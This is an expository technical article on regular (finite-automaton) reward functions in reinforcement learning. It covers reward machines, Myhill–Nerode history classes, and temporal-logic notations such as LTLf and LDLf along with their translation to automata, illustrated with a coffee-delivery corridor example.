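# Regular-language rewards in reinforcement learning: what finite automata can and cannot reward

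## Rewards that depend on history

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act by trying actions and collecting rewards. A reward function assigns a number to what the agent has just done, and the agent tries to maximize the sum of those numbers. In the standard model, each number depends only on the latest step, but many ordinary tasks need rewards that also depend on earlier steps. For example, a robot that brings coffee should earn a reward only if somebody asked for coffee, although handing over the cup looks the same either way.

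A reward for such a task has to depend on the history, the finite sequence of states and actions the agent has been through so far. Regular rewards are the history-dependent rewards that a finite automaton can compute. A finite automaton is a machine that has a fixed number of internal states and reads the history one step at a time. Researchers in planning and reinforcement learning settled on regular rewards because unrestricted history-dependent rewards are close to unusable.

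### The standard model

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) writes the reward as R(s, a, s′), one real number for each transition. A reward of this form is Markovian. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and in the simplest case it maps each state to one action. The discounted return of a reward sequence r₀, r₁, r₂, … is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every starting state.

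Transitions and rewards can each be Markovian or not, independently of the other. Below, the transitions stay Markovian and only the reward depends on the past. *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2018) restates the textbook result that, over an infinite run, an ordinary MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. This result can fail when the reward depends on the past, so the agent may need memory to act optimally.

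### A corridor with a coffee machine

An agent moves along a corridor of three cells, with a coffee machine C at the left end, a hall H in the middle and an office O at the right end. It starts in H and moves left or right at each step, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching O if it has visited C since its last delivery, or since the start if it has delivered nothing yet. Every other step gives a reward of 0.

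| Path so far | Latest transition | Reward for it |
|---|---|---|
| H, O | (H, right, O) | 0 |
| H, C, H, O | (H, right, O) | 1 |
| H, C, H, O, H, O | (H, right, O) | 0 |

All three paths end in the same transition, so a function R(s, a, s′) would have to give the same reward for each of them. No Markovian reward on these three cells matches the coffee rule.

The agent's policy has the same problem. If it depends only on location and involves no randomness, it must always go the same way from H. An agent that always goes left never reaches the office, and one that always goes right never reaches the machine, so both earn nothing. An agent that chooses randomly at H would occasionally make a delivery. One bit of memory is enough to deliver coffee reliably, because the agent can then go left when empty-handed and right when carrying coffee.

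The corridor is a simplified version of OfficeWorld, a common test environment. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) describe OfficeWorld as a 12 × 9 grid where one task is to visit the coffee machine and then the office. They point out that the agent's position alone cannot determine the reward. Their task ends when the agent delivers the coffee to the office, but in the corridor the agent continues after each delivery, so its memory has to reset each time.

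A learner that wrongly assumes a Markovian reward can settle on one action in each state, even when the reward requires a sequence of different actions. Gaon and Brafman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, describe a robot whose state records only current requests and deliveries. It may learn never to make coffee or always to make it, depending on how often people ask and how costly the coffee is. Their simplest experiment has one state and several levers, with a reward for pulling lever 1 four times in a row and then lever 3. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and R-max, end up pulling a single lever forever, which earns no reward.

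### Any function of the history

A non-Markovian reward is, in general, a function R from (S×A)*, the set of all finite sequences of state-action pairs, to the real numbers. If hᵢ is the history after i steps, the agent receives R(hᵢ) at step i, and Brafman and colleagues define the value of a run as R(h₁) + γR(h₂) + γ²R(h₃) + …, the same discounted sum as before. Where moves can fail, the history should also include the state the agent has just reached, and Parac and colleagues add it. The corridor doesn't need this addition because the pair (H, right) already determines that the agent arrives at O.

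Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove introduced decision processes with such rewards in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996). They observed that people often want to reward behaviour that extends over time, and that a rich enough state space can always encode the necessary history but is often difficult to build by hand. They instead attached values to formulas of a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happened when, and had an algorithm construct an equivalent MDP from the formulas. They gave the example of a reward for achieving a goal within k steps of a request in *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (1997).

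Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2006), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, imagine a care robot that is rewarded for making sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. Their smallest example has two states and gives a reward only the first time the agent enters the second one. Adding one bit to the state, to record whether this has happened, makes the reward Markovian.

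*Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) suggests that non-Markovian tasks are arguably the norm in practice, but whether a task is Markovian depends on how the designer defines the state. A coffee-delivery robot's task is Markovian if the state includes whether the robot is carrying coffee, but not if it includes only the robot's location. Every reward becomes Markovian if the state is the whole history, but then the agent would never be in the same state twice during a run, and nothing it learned in one state would carry over to the next.

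### What goes wrong without a restriction

Unlike the examples so far, most functions on (S×A)* have no short description. A Markovian reward for the corridor is a table with six entries, one for each cell and direction. Brafman and colleagues note that a history-dependent reward cannot be written as an explicit table, because there are infinitely many histories. The designer has to supply a rule instead, and a rule is a finite text. Finite texts are countable, meaning that one can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. Clemson University's *Uncountable and Undecidable* states the general principle for any collection of objects that each have a finite description.

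The set of reward functions is uncountable, even if the only rewards are 0 and 1. The proof is Cantor's diagonal argument, which *Lecture 5* (Vempala and Niu, 2019) applies to sets of strings. Number the histories h₁, h₂, h₃, … and suppose that f₁, f₂, f₃, … is a complete list of the 0/1 reward functions. Define a function g by g(hᵢ) = 1 − fᵢ(hᵢ). It differs from each fᵢ on hᵢ, so the list is not complete. Since finite descriptions are countable, almost every reward function has no finite description in any language.

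This alone is a rather weak reason to use only finite automata. Nobody would ask for a reward that nobody can specify, and the set of rewards that computer programs can calculate is also countable.

Learning is a more serious problem. With a Markovian reward, an agent in the corridor has nothing more to learn once it has tried both directions in all three cells. With an unrestricted reward, the rewards it has seen do not constrain those for histories it has not seen. There are 2ⁿ sequences of n moves, which is more than a million for n = 20. Suppose the agent has watched the coffee rule operate for a million steps. A rule that matches the coffee rule up to that point and gives a reward of −1 for every later delivery fits the record equally well. This rule also has a short description, so requiring rewards to be describable does not exclude it. Some further assumption has to exclude such rules,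 or at least rank them lower. Gaon and Brafman conclude that an exploring agent has to try whole sequences as well as individual state-action pairs, or it may never find some of the rewards.

Even an agent that knows the reward exactly may need unlimited memory to act on it. Suppose the reward in the corridor is 1 at every step as long as all moves so far have followed a fixed pattern: left at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and the other square numbers, and right at all other steps. After one wrong move, the reward is 0 for ever, so the optimal behaviour is to follow the pattern. If the agent's memory has m possible contents, there are 3m combinations of memory and cell. Without random choices, some combination must recur within 3m steps, and from then on the agent repeats the same cycle of moves. No cycle can match the pattern, because the gaps between square numbers keep growing. Random choices do not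 help, because only one move is right at each step, so no finite memory is enough to follow the pattern.

Discounting weakens the result, because an agent then needs unlimited memory only for exact optimality. University of Alberta's *Theoretical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* shows that if every reward lies between 0 and 1, everything after the first H steps adds at most γᴴ/(1 − γ) to the return. For γ = 0.9, the rewards after step 66 add less than 0.01 to a maximum possible return of 10, so an agent that plans the first 66 steps and then acts arbitrarily is nearly optimal. For γ = 0.99, the agent must plan 917 steps to stay within the same tolerance. If transitions are random, a nearly optimal agent may still need a separate decision for every history up to that length.

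A cap on episode length helps in much the same way. *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2020) proves that in episodic learning a finite automaton can encode any non-Markovian reward that takes finitely many values. The cap leaves only finitely many histories, so each can have its own automaton state. For corridor episodes of up to 20 moves, this takes about 2.1 million states. Such an automaton is just a lookup table, and the learner would have to visit every history to fill it in. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (2024) calls this kind of growth the "curse of history". A finite automaton is useful when it is small, so that many histories share a state.

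### Strings, languages and automata

The theory of computation has standard terms for finite descriptions of infinite sets of sequences. An alphabet Σ is a finite set of symbols. A string over Σ is a finite sequence of those symbols, Σ* is the set of all such strings, and a language is any subset of Σ*.

A regular expression describes a language with three operations: choice between alternatives (written +), one thing after another, and repetition any number of times, including none (written with a star). Over the alphabet {C, H, O}, the expression

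(H + O)* C (C + H + O)*

describes the strings that contain at least one C. Read as a path through the corridor, such a string is one on which the agent has been to the coffee machine.

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite set Q of states, an alphabet Σ, a start state q₀, a set F of accepting states, and a transition function δ that gives the next state for each current state and symbol. It accepts a string if it is in an accepting state after reading the last symbol. A DFA for the language above needs two states, "not yet" and "visited". It starts in "not yet", stays there on H and O, moves to "visited" on C, and never leaves. Only "visited" is accepting. On the string H, O, H, C, H, the automaton is in "not yet" after each of the first three symbols and in "visited" after each of the last two, so it accepts.

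DFAs and regular expressions describe exactly the same languages, the regular languages. Many simple-looking languages are not regular. University of Washington course slides give the example of the language of strings with some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s.

If we treat each state-action pair as one symbol, a history is a string, and the histories that earn a given reward form a language. Gaon and Brafman call the general non-Markovian reward "too complex to be of practical use because of its infinite structure" and propose to keep only rewards that are regular functions of the history. This restriction allows the coffee rule but excludes the square-number rule.

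Brafman and colleagues had already specified this class of rewards before 2020, using LDLf, a temporal logic with exactly the expressive power of regular expressions. Gaon and Brafman say they switched to regular languages partly because more readers know them. Unlike in the earlier work, their agent starts without knowing the reward and learns the automaton from experience.

Restricting rewards to regular languages removes two of the difficulties. There are only countably many regular languages, because each has a regular expression, which is itself a string (Ursinus College, *Weeks 11*, 2023). An agent that tracks the automaton's current state also has all the memory of the past it needs, and the amount is fixed in advance. The data problem remains. Any finite record of histories and rewards is consistent with infinitely many automata, including a large one that stores each observed history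 separately, so a learner needs either a preference for small automata or a way to ask about histories it has not yet seen.

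## What makes a reward function regular

In an environment with finite sets of states S and actions A, each step is a transition (s, a, s′). There are at most |S|²|A| distinct transitions, so they can serve as an alphabet Σ. A history h is a string over Σ, and R(h) is the reward the agent receives at the last step of h. Some strings cannot occur because each transition must start in the state where the previous one ended, and R may take any convenient value on those strings.

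There are two ways to define a regular reward. The first requires that R take finitely many values and that, for each value r, the histories with R(h) = r form a regular language. The second requires a Mealy machine, a finite-state machine that reads the history one transition at a time and outputs the correct reward at every step, based only on its current state and the transition it is reading. Gaon and Brafman use the first definition and look for an automaton that accepts exactly the rewarded histories. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) uses the second.

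The first definition needs both of its conditions. Suppose the reward at step n is 1/n. The histories that earn a given value are those of one particular length, and they form a regular language. But there are infinitely many values, so no finite machine reading a finite alphabet can output them all. Rounding the reward to one decimal place makes it regular, because it is then 0 from step 21 onwards and a machine only has to count to 20. *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* uses the same kind of rounding to show that, in episodes of limited length, a finite automaton can approximate any bounded reward as closely as desired.

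### Why the two definitions agree

If a finite machine M outputs R, then R takes finitely many values, because M has finitely many states and transitions. The histories with reward r are recognized by a DFA whose state records M's current state and the last reward M output, and which accepts when that reward is r.

For the other direction, suppose R takes the values r₁, …, r_k, and for each i a DFA Dᵢ accepts exactly the histories with reward rᵢ. A single machine can run all k automata in parallel. Its state is the list of their k current states, so it has finitely many states. Each history has exactly one reward, so after each transition exactly one automaton Dᵢ accepts, and the machine outputs the corresponding rᵢ. The machine's state and the new transition determine this output, as the second definition requires.

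The combined machine can be large. Three automata with four states each give up to 64 combined states, although many of these may be unreachable or redundant. Gaon and Brafman use this construction in an agent that learns a separate automaton for each type of reward and adds the states of all of them to the environment's state. They assume the agent can tell the types apart even when the amounts are equal, as when a robot earns the same reward for bringing coffee as for bringing tea.

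### The reward machine

Most recent work writes such machines in a form that Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define. Their reward machine reads events instead of raw transitions. It has these parts:

- a finite set U of machine states, with a start state u₀ in U;
- a finite set F of terminal states, separate from U, which end the task (F is empty if the task never ends);
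- a state-transition function δᵤ, which takes a machine state in U and a set of events and gives the next machine state, in U or F;
- a state-reward function δᵣ, which assigns to each machine state in U an entire reward function from S × A × S to the real numbers.

The events come from a finite set P of propositions, such as "the agent is at the coffee machine". A labelling function L maps each transition (s, a, s′) in the environment to the set of propositions that are true of it. The machine reads these sets as input, so its input alphabet is 2^P, the set of all subsets of P.

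At each step the machine is in some state u, and the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′. The agent receives the reward δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′), and the machine moves to δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)). The reward therefore depends on the machine's state before it moves.

Toro Icarte and colleagues also define a *simple* reward machine, in which δᵣ takes a machine state and a set of events and returns a number. One of their examples rewards an agent for bringing coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine moves from u₀ to a second state u₁ when the agent gets coffee, and from u₁ to a terminal state with reward 1 when the agent reaches the office. From either state, the machine moves to a terminal state with reward 0 if the agent steps on a decoration.

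The coffee rule in the corridor also has a simple reward machine with two states, but no terminal state, because deliveries continue. L maps a transition to {c} if it ends at the coffee machine C, to {o} if it ends at the office O, and to the empty set if it ends in the hall.

| Machine state | Events | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty-handed (start) | {c} | carrying | 0 |
| empty-handed | {o} | empty-handed | 0 |
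| empty-handed | none | empty-handed | 0 |
| carrying | {c} | carrying | 0 |
| carrying | {o} | empty-handed | 1 |
| carrying | none | carrying | 0 |

If the agent starts in H and moves through C, H, O, H and O, the machine outputs 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. The second arrival at the office earns no reward because the first returned the machine to "empty-handed". A complete table would also cover the event set {c, o}, but any entry would do because no cell is both coffee machine and office.

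### Only the memory has to be finite

Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that any Markovian reward has a reward machine with one state. The machine attaches the Markovian reward function to that state and never leaves it. The reward values can be any real numbers, and the environment can have infinitely many states. For example, a robot might move on a continuous floor and receive a reward of minus its distance from the office. This reward takes infinitely many values but requires no memory. The condition that a regular reward takes finitely many values thus follows from S and A being finite.

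A machine with two states can combine two such functions. The reward is minus the robot's distance from the coffee machine while it is empty-handed, and minus its distance from the office while it is carrying coffee. A simple reward machine cannot do this, because it has at most one output for each of the finitely many pairs of machine state and event set.

For finite S and A, the two kinds of machine can express the same reward functions if the labels are fine enough. A simple machine is a general machine in which δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′) depends only on u and L(s, a, s′). Conversely, if every transition has its own label, a simple machine can give each transition the same reward as the general machine does in each machine state. With coarser labels, a simple machine must give the same reward to any two transitions that share a label and occur in the same machine state.

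The meaning of "reward machine" varies between papers. Xu and colleagues use the term for the simple kind, while Trapasso and colleagues use it for an automaton that has rewards on its transitions and reads environment states directly. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) also replaces the labelling function with logical conditions on the environment state, one for each transition of the machine.

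All of these machines give a fixed reward for a given machine state and transition. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) points out that this excludes noisy rewards, such as the income from a mine when ore purity and the market price fluctuate. Its machines output probability distributions instead of numbers. If the noise reveals nothing else about the environment, an agent that maximizes expected return can replace each distribution with its mean, so an ordinary reward machine is enough to define the task. With noisy rewards, however, a learner can no longer reject a guessed machine after a single wrong prediction.

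### Accepting a history and rewarding it

A DFA that accepts the rewarded histories contains the same information as a reward machine with outputs 0 and 1, but it may need more states. For the corridor it needs three: empty-handed, carrying and just delivered. An agent that has just delivered coffee can earn the same future rewards as one that has never carried coffee. But the DFA has to accept in the first case and reject in the second, so it cannot use one state for both. The reward machine attaches the reward to the transition, so it needs only two states.

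The difference is larger when rewards take several values. In *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2020) describe a treasure hunt in which the agent can obtain a map, hire a guide, collect the treasure and sell it to a jeweller. Doing these in order earns 10, 70, 95 and 180. An agent that gets the map, then goes straight to the jeweller and then to the treasure, earns 10, 0 and 0. A single machine can output all these amounts, but a DFA can only separate the histories that earn one particular amount from the rest.

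A single DFA is enough if the rewards become part of its input. *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* converts a machine with n states into a DFA with n + 1 states that reads pairs of an event set and a reward. The DFA accepts a record if the machine would have output exactly the rewards in it. Otherwise, the DFA moves to the extra state and stays there. For the corridor, it rejects any record that starts with a reward of 1 for reaching the office.

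Anyone who turns a DFA into a reward must also decide when acceptance earns something, so the same DFA can define different rewards in different papers. In Gaon and Brafman's algorithms, the agent receives the reward whenever the DFA reaches an accepting state. With a DFA for "the agent has visited C", every step after the first visit then earns a reward, because the DFA never leaves its accepting state. Trapasso and colleagues suggest rewarding transitions that enter an accepting state. Xu and colleagues describe a stricter version for tasks with rare rewards, in which staying in an accepting state earns nothing and the machine can never return to such a state after leaving it.

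### The Myhill–Nerode test

Showing that a reward is regular by either definition requires finding an automaton. In 1957 John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved a theorem that characterizes regular languages without referring to a particular automaton. *An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010) gives a proof for languages, and nearly the same argument works for rewards.

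The notation hu means the history h followed by the continuation u. Two histories h and h′ are equivalent if R(hu) = R(h′u) for every non-empty continuation u. If the same events follow two equivalent histories, the agent earns the same reward at every later step. A history class consists of all the histories equivalent to a given one. The empty history, before the first step, also belongs to a class.

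By the theorem for rewards, R is regular exactly when it has finitely many history classes, and the number of classes is then the number of states in the smallest Mealy machine that outputs R. The machine reads the symbols that make up the histories, which are either transitions or event sets.

*A machine has at least as many states as there are classes.* If two histories leave the machine in the same state, any continuation produces the same outputs after either one, so the histories are equivalent. Histories from different classes must therefore lead to different states.

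*A machine with one state per class exists.* Suppose there are finitely many classes, and write [h] for the class of h. The machine's states are the classes, and it starts in the class of the empty history. When it is in state [h] and reads a symbol e, it outputs R(he) and moves to [he]. This rule is well defined if equivalent histories h and h′ give the same output and the same next state. The outputs R(he) and R(h′e) are equal because e is itself a continuation. The next states [he] and [h′e] are equal because any continuation u of he and h′e gives a continuation eu of h and h′. After reading any history h, the machine is in state [h], so it always outputs the correct reward.

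The smallest machine is also unique apart from the names of its states, as *Tree Automata* (2015) notes for Mealy machines in general. A Markovian reward has a single history class, because the next reward depends only on the next transition.

The definition of equivalence does not depend on the rewards the agent has already received. If it also required R(h) = R(h′), the classes would correspond to the states of a Moore machine, whose output is determined by the state it has just entered. The corridor would then have three classes, one for each state the DFA needed.

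The test also helps determine how much memory an agent needs. In *ALER* (2026), an agent sees a cue at the start of a corridor, passes a series of symbols and makes a decision at a junction. The paper calls two beginnings of an episode equivalent if the correct decision is the same after every continuation. An agent with the same memory after two beginnings makes the same decision after the same continuation, so to always be right it needs different memory contents for beginnings that are not equivalent. The link is looser for rewards, because an agent needs to distinguish two history classes only if it should act differently in them.

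### Three rewards and their classes

**Parity of door openings.** The reward is 1 at every step at which the agent has opened a door an even number of times so far, and 0 otherwise. There are two history classes, even and odd. They differ because a step without an opening earns 1 after an even number of openings and 0 after an odd number. Two histories with the same parity, such as one with two openings and one with two thousand, earn the same rewards if they continue in the same way.

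A machine with few states can still be hard for a learner to discover. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, trained neural networks on a task in which the agent chooses about half the symbols in a string of 0s and 1s and the rest are random. The agent sees every symbol and receives a reward at the end if the number of 1s is even. Random play achieves 67% of the best possible success rate. A2C, a basic learning algorithm, did no better, even with five times the usual training. PPO, a stronger one, reached about 80%. The network could track parity, since it did so perfectly when Allchin trained it directly on the correct machine state. The number of history classes measures how much memory a reward requires, but memory is only part of what makes a reward hard to learn.

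**The button was pressed five steps ago.** The reward at step t is 1 if the agent pressed a button at step t − 5. The machine has to store whether the agent pressed the button at each of the last five steps, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. No two of them are equivalent, because a difference at any of those steps changes the reward five steps after it. Each further step of delay doubles the number of classes, so a delay of 20 steps requires 1,048,576.

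A Moore machine would need 64 states here, because it also has to store the reward for the current step. Toro Icarte and colleagues mention needing fewer states as an advantage of Mealy machines when the outputs are plain numbers.

The count of 32 assumes that any sequence of presses is possible. If the button locks so that presses are always at least five steps apart, at most one of the last five steps can contain a press. Six states are then enough, one for each position of the press and one for no press. The six-state and 32-state machines give the same rewards on every history that can occur. Xu and colleagues note that several machines can encode the same reward, differing only on event sequences that the environment does not permit. The Myhill–Nerode test gives the smallest machine for a reward defined on all strings, but knowledge of the environment may allow a smaller one.

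**All ten rooms have been visited.** An agent starts in a hallway, and its reward at each step is 1 if it has visited all ten rooms by then and 0 otherwise. The machine has to store the set of rooms visited so far, and ten rooms have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets. Any two different sets are in different classes because some room r is in only one of them. If the agent then visits every room except r, it earns 1 if r was in its set and 0 if not. If the agent had to visit the rooms in a fixed order, the machine would only need to store how many it had completed, which takes 11 states.

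### Finite descriptions and finite memory

Gaon and Brafman's objection to infinite structure is a good argument against arbitrary functions, but not for finite automata in particular, because a computer program is also a finite text. A few lines of code can count how often the agent has opened a door and give a reward whenever the count is prime, but no finite automaton can compute this reward.

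If a description has to be a program that calculates the reward, the rewards with finite descriptions are exactly the computable ones. Allowing any precise definition adds rewards that no program can compute, such as "the reward at step n is 1 if the nth computer program eventually halts." When reward values are rational numbers, every regular reward is computable, but many computable rewards are not regular. When values can be any real number, some regular rewards are not computable, because a machine with one state can output a number whose digits no program can generate.

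Regularity mainly adds a fixed limit on memory. One bit is enough for the parity rule, five bits for the button and ten for the rooms, no matter how long the agent runs. Conversely, if a reward program never keeps more than m bits between steps, its memory has at most 2ᵐ possible contents, which can serve as the states of a finite machine. Regular rewards with rational values are therefore exactly the rewards that a program can compute while carrying a bounded amount of information between steps. The prime-number rule is not regular because its counter eventually outgrows any fixed memory.

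Limited memory also makes learning easier to analyse. L*, a standard algorithm for learning automata, treats histories as equivalent until it finds a continuation that separates them. If the smallest machine has n states, there are only n classes of histories to find. Rens and colleagues bound the number of queries L* needs by a polynomial in the number of input symbols, the length of the longest counterexample and n. If a reward has infinitely many classes, L* can keep separating histories forever.

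An algorithm can also check whether two reward machines always give the same rewards. It runs both machines on the same inputs and lists every pair of states that they can reach at the same time. Machines with n and m states have at most nm such pairs. If the outputs differ for some pair and some input, the machines define different rewards. Otherwise, they agree on every history. One can also reduce both machines to their smallest forms and compare those, as *On the Average Complexity of Moore's State Minimization Algorithm* (2009) describes for regular languages.

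No algorithm can decide, for any two reward programs, whether they agree on every history. For any program X, we can write one reward program that always gives 0 and another that gives 1 at step n if X halts within n steps, and 0 otherwise. Both are easy to compute, but they agree on every history exactly when X never halts. A general method for comparing reward programs would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

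## Writing a regular reward down and checking it

The reward machine for the corridor fits in a table with six rows, but the machine for visiting ten rooms has 1,024 states, too many to write out comfortably by hand. A designer can instead write a short formula and let a program build the machine. Researchers have used several notations for these formulas. Some cannot express every regular reward, and in some, a short formula can produce a very large machine.

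### One reward in six notations

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for delivering coffee if somebody has asked for coffee since its last delivery, or since the start if it has delivered nothing yet. The letter r stands for a step in which somebody asks, d for a step in which the robot delivers, and n for a step with neither. Requests and deliveries never happen in the same step.

A reward machine drawn by hand needs two states, "no request" and "open request". It moves from "no request" to "open request" on r, with reward 0, and back on d, with reward 1. Otherwise it stays in the same state and outputs 0.

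The histories whose last step earns the reward also match a regular expression:

`(r + d + n)* r (r + n)* d`

Anything may happen first, then a request comes, and then no delivery occurs until the last step. Brafman and colleagues point out that regular expressions have no direct way to write "and" or "not". This makes it awkward to add a condition such as "and the robot has never entered the kitchen".

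Temporal logics have "and" (∧) and "not" (¬), along with operators for time. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove used past-time linear temporal logic (PLTL), which looks back from the current step. Its operator Y, for "yesterday", refers to the previous step. The formula p S q, "p since q", means that q held at some step up to now and p has held at every step after that one. The coffee rule becomes:

`d ∧ Y(¬d S r)`

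LTLf, linear temporal logic on finite traces, looks forward from the first step. (A trace is a sequence of steps.) F means "eventually", X means "at the next step", and p U q means that p holds until q does. The symbol "last" is true only at the final step, which is the current one if the trace is the history so far:

`F(r ∧ X(¬d U (d ∧ last)))`

De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), proposed LDLf, which allows regular expressions inside formulas. In LDLf, ⟨ρ⟩φ means that some stretch of the trace, starting at the current step, matches the expression ρ, and that φ holds where the stretch ends. The symbol "end" is true only after the last step:

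`⟨true*; r; (¬d)*; d⟩end`

LDLf keeps "and" and "not", and Brafman and colleagues show that it can also express small programs with "if" and "while".

Thiébaux and colleagues used $FLTL, a forward-looking logic with a special symbol for receiving a reward. With G for "always" and W for an "until" that may wait forever, the coffee rule is:

`G(r → X(¬d W (d ∧ $)))`

The agent receives a reward at a step only if the formula would otherwise be false. *Implementation and Comparison of Solution Methods for Decision Processes with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2012) describes such a formula as a recipe for distributing rewards from the current state onwards. Some recipes don't make sense. For example, `X p → $` requires a reward now if p holds at the next step, before anyone can know whether it will. Thiébaux and colleagues therefore focused on a class of well-behaved formulas that they called reward-normal.

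### When a formula earns a reward

In PLTL, LTLf and LDLf, a formula describes a set of histories. The agent usually earns the reward at every step where its history so far is in the set, which can surprise a designer. Brafman and colleagues give the example of a formula for "every coffee request will eventually be served". A history satisfies this formula whenever no request is open, so a robot with this reward earns it at every step where nobody is waiting, even if nobody has ever asked for coffee.

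*Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL* (Camacho, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a care robot that earns 100 if its patient takes medication, but not before lunch. Under the paper's first formula, the robot keeps earning 100 at every later step, so the paper also gives a longer formula that rewards only the first occurrence. Brafman and colleagues also describe how to reward only complete runs, by adding a "stop" action that ends the run and requiring in every formula that the agent has taken it.

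### Which regular languages each notation reaches

Regular expressions, hand-drawn machines and LDLf can express all regular languages, while LTLf and PLTL can express only the star-free ones. A language is star-free if one can build it from single symbols using choice, concatenation and complement ("every string except these"), without the star. The coffee rule is star-free even though its regular expression contains two stars, because (r + d + n)* is the complement of the empty language and (r + n)* is the complement of the set of strings that contain a d.

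The parity of door openings is regular but not star-free. By a theorem of Marcel-Paul Schützenberger, every star-free language has a number k such that replacing k consecutive copies of any block with k + 1 copies never changes whether a string belongs to the language. For parity, one more opening always changes the answer, so no such k exists. LTLf therefore has no formula for this reward, but LDLf does. With o for a step in which the agent opens the door, it is:

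`⟨((¬o)*; o; (¬o)*; o)*; (¬o)*⟩end`

A reward at every eighth step is out of reach of LTLf for the same reason, unless the environment's state includes a clock.

Brafman and colleagues report later work showing that every reward-normal $FLTL formula has an equivalent regular expression, so these formulas define only regular rewards. They also cite a 2014 variant that can express all regular languages.

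### From formula to automaton

Past-time formulas are the easiest to translate. A program for `d ∧ Y(¬d S r)` needs one bit, which records whether `¬d S r` held at the previous step. At each step, the agent earns 1 if d happens while the bit is on. The program then turns the bit on if r happened, turns it off if d happened without r, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. This is the two-state machine from before.

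*LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) explains that, in general, the automaton's state is the set of subformulas that hold on the history so far. A formula with n subformulas therefore gives an automaton with at most 2ⁿ states.

Forward-looking formulas concern steps that have not happened yet, so their automata have to track what must still happen. Let A be the LTLf formula for the coffee rule, and B its part `¬d U (d ∧ last)`. After a request, A can come true in two ways. Either the final delivery serves this request and B must hold from the next step on, or it serves a later request and A must still come true. A nondeterministic automaton (NFA), which may have several possible next states, can follow either option. If d happens while B is the condition to satisfy, the only remaining condition, E, is that the trace ends there.

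A DFA has only one next state, so it has to track all the options together:

| Remaining options | On r | On d | On n |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | A or B | A | A |
| A or B | A or B | A or E | A or B |
| A or E | A or B | A | A |

The only accepting state is "A or E", which means the robot has just served a request. The DFA has three states and the reward machine has two, as in the corridor.

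In the worst case, this method produces a very large DFA. Each NFA state is a set of conditions that must all hold, so n subformulas can produce 2ⁿ NFA states. Each DFA state is a set of NFA states, so there can be 2^(2ⁿ) DFA states. For n = 5, that is about 4.3 billion, compared with 32 for the past-time method. Brafman and colleagues give the same double exponential bound for LDLf and show how to compute only the current DFA state after each step, without building the whole automaton.

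A regular expression has an NFA of about its own length, and the DFA can be exponentially larger. "The agent pressed the button five steps ago" shows the growth. With p for a press and n for no press, the expression is:

`(p + n)* p (p + n)(p + n)(p + n)(p + n)(p + n)`

Its NFA needs 7 states, and its smallest DFA has 64.

For $FLTL, a program rewrites the formula after every step into a formula for the rest of the run. Each new formula combines subformulas of the original using "and", "or" and "not", so if the original has n subformulas, there are at most 2^(2ⁿ) logically different formulas. The program creates them only as the planner explores.

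| Notation | Languages it reaches | Worst-case size of the DFA |
|---|---|---|
| PLTL | star-free | exponential |
| LTLf | star-free | double exponential |
| LDLf | all regular | double exponential |
| Past-time LDLf | all regular | exponential |
| Regular expressions | all regular | exponential |
| $FLTL, reward-normal | regular, perhaps not all | at most double exponential |
| Hand-drawn machine | all regular | no translation needed |

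Older papers give a larger figure for PLTL. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) lists its translation as double exponential. *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues, 2020) removes one exponential for both past-time logics by using an old result about reversed languages. *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) stresses that designers benefit only if they can state the property concisely in past-time form. That is not always possible. *LTL over Finite Words Can Be Exponentially More Succinct Than Pure-Past LTL* (Artale, Geatti and colleagues) shows that some properties have exponentially shorter formulas in LTLf than in past-time logic, while the reverse is true for others.

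Typical formulas come nowhere near these bounds. *DeepDFA* (2026) notes that the DFA for an LTLf formula is often quite small in practice.

### Combining several rewards

Designers often want to reward several things at once. Brafman and colleagues write a reward as a list of formulas, each with an amount, and the agent receives the sum of the amounts for the formulas its history satisfies. They build the smallest DFA for each formula and run them all in parallel with the environment.

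They prove that the combination is minimal if each DFA is. Two different combined states must differ in at least one component. Because that component's DFA is minimal, some continuation leads to acceptance from one of its two states and not from the other. Merging the combined states would therefore lose information about whether that formula will hold. The construction is also compositional, so a designer can add a reward formula by adding one more minimal DFA, without changing the others.

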